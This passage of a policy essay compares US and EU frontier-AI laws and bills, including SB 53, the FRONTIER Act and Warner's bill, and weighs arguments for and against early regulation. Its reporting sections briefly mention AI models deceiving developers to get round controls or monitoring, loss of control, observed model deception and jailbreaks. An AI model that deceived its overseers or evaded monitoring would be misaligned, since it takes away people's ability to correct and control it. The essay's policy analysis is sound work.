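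The draft met opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. One safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents. A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both counted over three years, must also register, publish a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework. It must normally also send the government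 a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. SB 1047's critics had worried about start-ups, and this bill would exempt any start-up that has not spent $1 billion on AI development from all of these extra duties.

The top tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in development spending. These companies would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The test is sensible, but it requires the verifier to weigh a probability that nobody can yet measure. The industry's own proposals face the same difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the main requirements in a federal blueprint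 from OpenAI, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist.

A less noticed clause lets the Commerce Department raise the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them, even though the department is supposed to set them to include every developer whose work presents catastrophic risk. If better algorithms let a company build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the department could not extend the law to that model without new legislation from Congress. The sponsors seem to have worried more about covering too many companies than about missing one.

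The strongest provision is an emergency power, which the sponsors describe in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would require written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

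Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, put forward the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) in July. The bill defines a frontier model by what it can do and sets no compute threshold. It would cover any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, economic security or public health, and a new board of officials and outside experts would work out how to test for this. A company would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to such a model, including its weights, at least 21 days before releasing it.

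The bill gives the NSA no express power to refuse a release, but its penalty clause is muddled. A company that withholds access would owe at least $100,000 for each day its model is on the market without "voluntary security guidance" from the agency. Read literally, the clause fines the company until it obtains guidance that the rest of the bill treats as optional. Cruz blocked another AI safety bill from Warner in the Senate on September 29. Warner promised to keep pushing it, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

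CSIS concluded in June that the kill switch was losing support, since none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan included one. The Hugging Face hack revived the idea within weeks. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm.

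In the Senate, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar worked on a bill with Cruz and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. Insiders described it as the only one with a chance before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). As of mid-September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

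The House was no faster. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor as of September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes part of Congress's difficulty to Trump's continued opposition to regulation.

| Measure | Who it covers | Which harms | Main duties | Penalties | Status |
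|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Largely as California | Largely as California | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours; ownership filings | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
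| Illinois SB 315 | Largely as California | Largely as California | As New York, plus independent audits and whistleblower protection | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | Passed; awaiting signature in June 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 operations, and others the Commission designates | Broader: includes harm to fundamental rights and to society | Testing, risk reduction, security, reports of serious incidents | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
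| Great American AI Act draft | Models above 10^26 operations, if revenue exceeds $50 million | As California, but not limited to one incident | Framework, audits every six months, incident reports within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10^26 operations; two higher tiers by revenue and spending | As California, plus help with cyber weapons | Framework, audits, incident reports within 72 hours, obedience to emergency orders | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Introduced July 2026 |
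| Warner's July bill | Models that perform well at dangerous tasks | Serious risks to national security, the economy or public health | NSA access 21 days before release; registration | At least $100,000 a day | Introduced July 2026 |

Amodei's proposed speed limits on AI self-improvement, and the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar promised, would go beyond everything in the table.

### Reporting an incident, from trigger to penalty

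Nearly all of these measures include a duty to report incidents, and small differences in wording decide what a regulator hears about. Under SB 53 the duty applies to every developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue. It begins when the developer discovers one of four things:

1. Someone has stolen, altered or gained access to a model's weights, and death or injury has resulted.
2. A catastrophic risk has come about and caused harm.
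3. The developer has lost control of a model, and death or injury has resulted.
4. A model has deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer then has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If the developer fails to report, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone has suffered harm, and a company could argue for a long time about whether a model "deceived" it.

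Obernolte and Trahan tried two ways of widening the range of incidents that must be reported. Their June draft dropped the injury requirement and added any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Read literally, that phrase would include every jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards), and regulators might have received thousands of reports about trivial incidents. The July bill removed the phrase. It still made theft of model weights and loss of control reportable even if no one was injured, and it restored the clause on deception.

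The July bill also shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours after the developer has enough information to reasonably believe an incident has happened. A company that took the 15 days California allows would be 12 days late and could owe up to $12 million, because each day late is a separate violation. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. State attorneys general could also request them, and could sue if the federal government had not already done so. Congress would get only anonymised totals, starting in 2028.

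If this bill had been law in July, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack within three days. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control in the legal sense if its staff were able to shut the models down once they noticed. Adding a definition would be an easy improvement.

European reporting deadlines depend on the severity of the harm. Under the Code of Practice, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to 15 days to report some other harms.

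### The fight over preemption

Most of the broad federal proposals would also preempt, or override, state law. In 2025 Congress came close to preempting state AI laws without replacing them. A budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on such laws, which negotiators cut to five years before the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so SB 53 stayed in force. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override present and future state rules.

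The June draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model, but they could still regulate how people sell and use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state laws do not fit neatly into either category. States could probably still enforce a rule about how a company offers a chatbot to children, but they might not be able to enforce one that makes the company train the chatbot differently. Trahan's office expected the draft to override a California law on disclosing training data, which is unrelated to catastrophe.

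The FRONTIER Act narrows this to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. General laws, laws protecting minors, and rules on how people deploy and use AI would remain in force. The sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as the laws they have in mind.

Supporters argue that one national rule is easier to follow than fifty. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasted the bill with a "fifty-state" patchwork in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. But the three state laws are so alike that the patchwork on catastrophic risk is still small. CSIS, by contrast, sees the states as useful test beds and suggests that letting their laws develop could speed up a national one, because Congress could copy what worked.

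A more practical objection is that the bill could displace state laws before the federal rules take effect. Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules, and companies would have at least a year before publishing their frameworks. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praises the bill, wants states to keep their laws until the federal replacements are ready. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal version might not survive review. Congress could meet both concerns by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin. Companies would lose little, since they already follow the state rules.

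Preemption would also weaken protections for employees. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers at frontier developers, and the June draft had its own protections, but the July bill has none. An employee could report an incident to the Under Secretary, as any member of the public could, but the bill would not stop the company from firing that employee for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also raises this omission. The omission matters more than usual because employees are often the only people who know that a model has misbehaved.

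### What the White House has done without Congress

The Trump administration opposes most AI regulation but has intervened over particular models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited release to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then discussed an order that would allow future models to be released only "after they've been proven safe". That would have been stricter than SB 1047, which required reasonable care.

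Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in June, imposes no such requirements. Companies may choose to give the government access to a model before release. The order mostly assigns tasks to agencies, such as setting up a clearinghouse where they and the companies can share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. A Commerce Department centre also has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release. The reviews that began in August and the White House framework that companies were adopting in October are voluntary too, so a company can withdraw at any time.

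On June 12 the government went much further, issuing an export-control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Export controls normally restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, so officials could act against particular models without any AI law. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators demanded that the administration explain how it judges a model's risk to national security. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes the responses to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as "haphazard".

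The episode suggests that companies may face government interference even without catastrophe laws. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency power, which requires written findings, time limits and a hearing. A company that doubts AI poses catastrophic risks might still prefer that procedure to a sudden directive. But officials could avoid the procedure by giving another reason for the restriction, such as ordinary export policy.

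### How much each measure assumes

A legislator can vote to require published safety plans without believing that an AI catastrophe is likely. Preparing the plans takes some staff time, but the public learns how some very large companies test their products even if the risk turns out to be negligible. In 2025 Anthropic offered legislators a transparency framework with roughly these requirements. It even left out security for model weights, which every other framework in the CSIS comparison included.

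Incident reporting assumes slightly more, even though the duty to report depends on an actual event rather than a forecast. Counting incidents that caused no harm makes sense only if regulators can learn about large failures from small ones. Aviation engineers take this for granted, but it hasn't been proven for AI, though it is plausible.

The yearly compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act checks whether a company has kept its own promises. This requires no view about catastrophe, so the audit assumes hardly more than the plan itself. Warner's July bill assumes that some models are good at dangerous tasks and that the NSA could discover this in three weeks. Researchers can test these claims about capability without predicting that anyone will use the models to do harm. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would need to assume much more, because they would have to compare a model's benefits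 with its chance of causing a disaster.

Emergency powers are harder to classify. Congress only has to think an emergency is possible to create such a power, but to use it, the commerce secretary would have to find that a specific model poses a present or impending catastrophic risk, and defend that finding at a hearing if the company asked for one. Most of the burden of proof therefore falls on the secretary rather than on Congress. This seems a reasonable way to legislate under uncertainty if officials can gather evidence fast enough to use the power.

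Amodei's proposed limits on self-improvement would apply before anyone had found a dangerous model, so they depend on a forecast that AI will advance too quickly for companies to control what they build. Supporting a ban on superintelligence also requires believing that companies could build it fairly soon, that they could not make it safe first, and that a ban would hold, including in China. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely could still support a ban because the loss would be so great, but the case would then depend almost entirely on theory and expert judgement.

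If "doomer bill" means a law that makes sense only to people who expect disaster, the Sanders bill comes closest, and whether Amodei's speed limits qualify is debatable. The label does not fit SB 53, which forbids no model and requires companies to describe precautions that many of them already take. It also fits the FRONTIER Act poorly. Three of the first five sponsors listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* are Republicans, and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the bill as "light-touch" in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, which collects only endorsements.

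## Arguments from principle for and against acting early

A legislator who does not know how likely an AI catastrophe is can still use simple arithmetic to work out how likely it would have to be for a particular law to be worth its cost. The calculation is useful because many arguments for and against catastrophe laws rest on different guesses at one of its numbers.

### The break-even probability

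Suppose a law costs C a year, and each year there is a probability p of a disaster that would cause a loss of L. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, or p × L. The law removes a fraction r of this, either by making the disaster less likely or by limiting the damage. It is worth passing if the saving, r × p × L, is greater than C. In other words, it is worth passing when

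p > C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose a law costs $500 million a year and targets a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If the law removes 10% of the loss, or $100 billion, it breaks even when the probability of the disaster is 0.5% a year, or one disaster every 200 years on average. If it removes only 1%, the break-even probability is 5% a year, or one every 20 years. Someone who puts the risk at 2% a year should support the law if it removes 10% of the loss and oppose it if it removes 1%.

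| Yearly cost of the law | Loss in a disaster | Share of the loss removed | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1 trillion | 10% | 0.5% |
| $500 million | $1 trillion | 1% | 5% |
| $10 million | $1 trillion | 1% | 0.1% |
| $500 million | $1 billion | 10% | None: it would take more than five disasters a year |

These round numbers are only illustrative, but they show that r matters as much as p. Public argument is mostly about p, yet a tenfold mistake about how well a law works changes the answer as much as a tenfold mistake about the danger, and there is no record of AI laws preventing disasters from which to estimate r. The $10 million law shows why supporters of light disclosure rules can admit that such rules may do little and still support them. The last row uses SB 53's $1 billion threshold. A law costing $500 million a year could not pay for itself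 by preventing $1 billion disasters, so supporters of an expensive law have to argue that much larger ones are possible.

### Unlimited losses and Pascal's mugging

The break-even probability falls as L rises. If the loss is $1 quadrillion (a thousand trillion) and a $500 million law removes 1% of it, the law breaks even at 0.005% a year, or one chance in 20,000. Some people think human extinction would be far worse, because it would also prevent future generations from being born. If L has no limit, any probability above zero justifies the law, even if it costs a trillion dollars a year.

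Critics call this kind of reasoning Pascal's mugging. The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they think God unlikely to exist, because the possible reward is infinite. In the modern version, as the programmer Bram Cohen tells it in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, a stranger asks for $20 and promises an absurdly large sum in return. The victim thinks the promise is almost certainly false but pays anyway, reasoning that even a tiny chance of such a huge sum is worth more than $20. Cohen imagines a planet where everybody reasons like this and con artists end up with the whole economy.

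Opponents of regulation could use the same reasoning by claiming a tiny chance that a law will delay the AI system that would have saved humanity from a plague. If the possible loss is unlimited on both sides, the reasoning supports both passing the law and repealing it.

The charge is fair against people who say the probability hardly matters. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes close to this when it says the possible impact "dwarfs the probability in scale". But the charge does not fit someone who thinks a trillion-dollar disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. That estimate may be wrong, but a 1% risk is an ordinary reason to take precautions. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* objects that people have used a bad argument about one-in-a-sextillion chances to dismiss all work on existential risk.

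The same essay concedes that the more speculative a plan is, the more its results tend to fall short of the best estimate, because people choose the plan that looks best, and it looks best partly because of their mistakes. This is a reason to assume a low r for an untested law. A legislator can also guard against the mugging by capping L, for example at the damage to people now alive, and checking whether the law still passes the test.

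### Waiting to learn

The formula compares only passing a law now with never passing it, but a legislature can also wait for better evidence. Suppose a danger has a 2% chance of being real and would cause a loss of 1,000, in any unit, if it is. A law would itself impose a loss of 5 and would halve the loss from the danger. The expected loss is 15 if the law passes now (5 plus 2% of 500) and 20 if it never passes (2% of 1,000).

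Now suppose that the legislature waits, and that waiting will reveal the truth. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, nobody pays anything. If it is real and the warning comes in time, the legislature passes the law and the total cost is 505. But if the danger is real, there is some probability q that the harm arrives first, and then the cost is the full 1,000. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

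0.02 × [1,000q + 505(1 − q)] = 10.1 + 9.9q

This is more than 15 only when q is above 0.495. Two people can therefore agree on the size of the danger, its probability and the value of the law, but disagree about passing it now because only one of them expects a warning in time. If the law costs 1 instead of 5, acting now is better whenever q is above about 10%.

Evidence of a danger comes in time only if it leaves long enough to pass a law. California took about 19 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53, which took effect three months later. Amodei's warning about a botnet had a timeframe of 6 to 12 months. If dangers develop that fast, a legislature that starts work when the evidence becomes clear will probably finish too late, although an existing emergency power might be fast enough.

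A legislature can also spend money to make q smaller. Suppose that without any law the harm would come first 80% of the time, so that waiting costs about 18. A reporting rule that costs 0.5 and cuts this chance to 40% lowers the cost of waiting to about 14.6, slightly less than the 15 for passing the full law at once. Similarly, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they buy an "option" to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share at a fixed price. For AI, the option could be a reporting system or a staff of government experts. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a paper by the research organisation RAND that advises the United States to buy several such options, including emergency plans and ways to see who has large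 amounts of computing power.

Irreversibility is hard to define, however. Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. If a law delays a medicine by two years, the deaths caused by the delay are irreversible too.

The calculation also assumes that a law works equally well whenever a legislature passes it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave reasons to doubt this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. His example was a British royal commission of the early twentieth century, which thought the worst problem with the motor car was the dust from untarred roads. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This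 problem is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

Each half of the dilemma can reverse the result above. If a late law removes only a quarter of the loss because AI is by then entrenched, waiting costs at least 15.1, and acting now is better even if the warning always comes in time. If instead the early law removes only a quarter of the loss because legislators aimed it at the wrong problem, acting now costs 20, which is no better than doing nothing. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and the FRONTIER Act's temporary emergency orders follow that advice better than a permanent ban would.

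### The precautionary principle

Supporters of early action often appeal to the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious harm. How much the principle demands depends on its wording. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two versions. The United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992 covers threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and calls only for "cost-effective" measures. The Wingspread version, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity.

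Under the Rio version of the precautionary principle, doubt about AI catastrophe is not enough reason by itself to reject a law like SB 53, but the law must still be cost-effective. Under the Wingspread version, a developer might have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, discussed a similar rule in spring 2026.

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, calls the weaker versions of the precautionary principle sensible. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he objects that the strong versions lead "in no direction at all". Every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risk forbids everything. Suppose a government blocks the release of a model that is good at finding software flaws. This may keep the model away from criminals, but it also keeps it away from hospitals that could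 have used it to find and repair their own flaws. A strong precautionary principle would forbid both releasing the model and withholding it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

Sunstein still accepts a narrower rule in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), where he argues that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He thinks people sometimes underestimate how bad a catastrophic loss would be, even after allowing for its low probability, and that politicians delay without good reason when the burdens come now and the benefits come much later. He also relies on the distinction between risk, where the odds are known, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where they are not. A critic can reply that people also make the opposite mistake and fear a vivid disaster,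 such as a robot uprising, more than the evidence warrants.

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), by the law professor Matthew Tokson, applies this line of thought to AI. It recommends *maximin*, which means choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the example above, the worst outcome is a cost of 505 with the law and 1,000 without it, so maximin favours the law, and nobody has to estimate the odds. But maximin would also favour the law if it cost 499, since the worst outcome would be 999, still below 1,000. It would do so even if the danger had one chance in a billion of being real, which is much the same defect as an unlimited L has.

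Tokson avoids that result by applying maximin only where there is a meaningful risk of catastrophe. That restriction is reasonable, but a legislator then needs at least a rough probability to know whether the rule applies. Tokson thinks expert opinion and past cases can supply one, which his opponents deny. His best argument is that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without exact odds, and a rule that forbade them to act on AI until someone had measured the risk would forbid much of that as well.

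### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should by default be free to experiment with new technology, unless somebody makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. He thinks society can deal with most other problems as they appear, through the courts, existing law and ordinary adaptation. He also thinks that if governments make policy out of fear of the worst cases, the best cases will never happen, and people won't know what benefits they missed.

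In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) call the alarm about AI a "technopanic", an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. Earlier false alarms are a good reason to doubt new ones in general, but they cannot show whether a particular alarm is false. James Broughel's complaint in *Rules for Robots* is easier to check. He thinks many AI proposals are "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rule-making, in which the government adopts a solution before anyone has established that there is a problem. His examples include proposals for a federal AI agency and licences for advanced models, which he says often lack detail about both the problem and the remedy.

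Thierer's approach works well when mistakes are small and people can learn from them. If an app gives bad restaurant advice, its maker fixes it or goes out of business. The approach is poorly suited to cases where the first mistake is very large. His exception for serious harm leaves room for a catastrophe law, so he disagrees with its supporters largely about whether they have made their case. Broughel likewise says that existential risks should have priority once somebody shows that the danger is large enough, but it is unclear what evidence could show this for a disaster with no precedent.

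### Resilience against nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case against drastic early action in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. Electricity hardly raised factories' productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened, because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from it. If AI spreads as slowly, societies will usually see problems coming, and q in the calculation above will be low.

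Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk *speculative* if nobody knows whether it is zero and further research could settle the question. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the matter. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because the uncertainty is about how future events will unfold, and more observation would do little to resolve it. The two regard a disaster from a misaligned AI as by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss. They doubt that anyone would give great power to a system that takes commands too literally, since a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly would soon be taken out of use. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but consider it an engineering problem.

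They reject expected-loss calculations like the ones above because they do not trust probabilities of AI catastrophe. They prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI is correct. They also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson objects that this principle, taken seriously, would rule out much existing law.

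Their practical argument compares two strategies. *Nonproliferation* means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls, licences or a ban on open-weight models. *Resilience* means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. In phishing, for example, a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a criminal or a marketing department, so safeguards inside the model either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters and secure browsers work regardless of who or what wrote the message.

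Narayanan and Kapoor think that nonproliferation could make things worse. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so a government would need increasingly harsh measures to maintain the restrictions. Fewer companies would supply everyone's AI, and a flaw in one model could affect thousands of products at once, just as worms could exploit the same flaw in many computers when most ran Microsoft Windows. Defenders and safety researchers outside those companies would lose access to the best tools. If a model's weights then leaked, society would have few other defences. If they are right, r in the break-even formula would be negative, and no probability of disaster could justify the law.

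They admit that their own approach has a similar problem. Open models would help people defend themselves against ordinary misuse, but could also make a superintelligence harder to control if anyone ever builds one. They recommend promoting open models cautiously and being ready to change course.

In May 2026 they returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, who admired their first essay but thought that AI's risks might be abnormal enough to justify extraordinary measures. They list three signs that an intervention is extraordinary:

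- It restricts people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these signs an intervention shows, the stronger its justification has to be. SB 53 barely shows any of them, since a legislature passed it and it doesn't stop companies from releasing models. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would restrict developers because of anticipated harm, but under a procedure that Congress had set. The export-control directive against two Anthropic models, which the government issued a few weeks after the essay appeared, seems to show all three.

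The essay also explains why controls that worked tolerably well for nuclear weapons may not work for AI. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and fairly easy to track. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and the essay estimates that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If restrictions gain only a few months, it argues, the urgent task is to use that time to strengthen defences. It gives the example of fuzzers, which find flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have been far better than unaided humans at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them, yet they have mostly helped defenders. To defend against biological weapons, the essay proposes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

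Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this may be painful. They recall that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites in the early years of the internet, and they think that schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk. They also concede that the slow spread of AI through the economy offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before causing harm. Their main reason for expecting a low q therefore does not apply to misuse, where their case depends on how good the defences are.

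The essay acknowledges the biggest weakness of resilience, which is that governments have not paid for it. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, all of which are hard for the federal government to secure. The president alone can restrict a few AI companies, and the companies would bear most of the cost. A legislator comparing the two strategies should therefore ask how much resilience the government will fund. If it will fund very little, resilience's advantage in theory is a weak argument against restrictions.

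### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, wrote *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* as a long response to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group disagrees with them mainly about the speed of progress. It expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years of the response's writing, and expects defences designed for today's systems to stop working once that happens. But it also argues that setting "speculative risk" aside as a category is a mistake even for people who expect slower progress.

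Narayanan and Kapoor class nuclear war as a non-speculative risk. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in one. The AI Futures Project concludes that the odds of nuclear war are also a matter of judgement, and that AI is a harder case of the same kind. It adds that Narayanan and Kapoor apply their test unevenly, because they worry about AI eroding social trust, and nobody has a precise model of that either. *AI is not normal technology* also disputes the distinction between speculative and non-speculative risks, arguing that what AI does will depend on billions of future decisions about how to use it, which makes it more like nuclear war than like an asteroid on a fixed path.

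The AI Futures Project also cites the coronavirus pandemic as a case in which people waited too long. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the virus. "Growthers" saw how fast it was spreading in Wuhan and expected a global pandemic. "Base-raters" replied that very bad outcomes are rare, and that this one depended on unproven assumptions about other countries. The growthers were right, and by the time the people who wanted proof had it, the virus had already spread widely. The group acknowledges that other alarms came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. It criticizes people who are very uncertain whether something is dangerous but act as if they were certain that it is safe.

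That complaint is not quite fair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who support early-warning systems, incident reporting and more research. The AI Futures Project admits that they never explicitly tell policymakers to ignore speculative risks. The criticism of "speculative" as a category is stronger. In their sense, a speculative risk is one that research could resolve, but research may not do so before the harm arrives. Astronomers had seven years and a predictable orbit to work with, while AI researchers don't know when the harm would arrive and have nothing as predictable to study, so the label cannot by itself justify waiting.

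In its reply on resilience, the AI Futures Project borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password will stop most of the others, but nothing will stop Mossad. The AI Futures Project argues that filters and secure browsers defend against ordinary criminals, whereas a hostile superintelligence would be more like Mossad, so the important thing is to avoid creating one. It adds that defensive AI will not help if the defenders' systems are misaligned too. This reasoning is persuasive if AI becomes that capable, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt, but it has little bearing on a criminal using a present-day model.

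The group also disputes that spreading AI widely makes society more adaptable. It suggests that a government trying to cut off money to terrorists quickly would find this easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It also rejects the idea that safety advocates want to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. It expects the large companies to reach dangerous capabilities first, and would start by regulating them.

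### What both camps would accept

The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies". In November 2025 members of both camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that AI should not yet control critical systems by itself. They also agreed that frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should evaluate models during and after training, and that whistleblowers need better protection. Most of SB 53 and much of the FRONTIER Act fall within these areas of agreement.

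The two camps' joint predictions have held up less well than their joint policies. Both the camp that expects slow change and the one that expects fast change thought that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. *AI is not normal technology* reports that in 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Both camps underestimated AI's progress, which is a reason to raise one's estimate of q.

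The two sides still disagree about limits on development, though the gap has narrowed a little. In a note of September 2026, Narayanan wrote that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement could upset the balance that keeps people in control. He called this closed loop "arguably a much more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds", though he does not think such a loop is close and doubts it would lead to superintelligence. Amodei's proposed speed limits target the same process.

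Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a nonprofit that will regularly test whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, partly to get early warning of self-improvement. In the first test, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Repeating such tests is a cheap way to lower q if a legislature can act after a worrying result and before the harm.

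## What tests on AI models show

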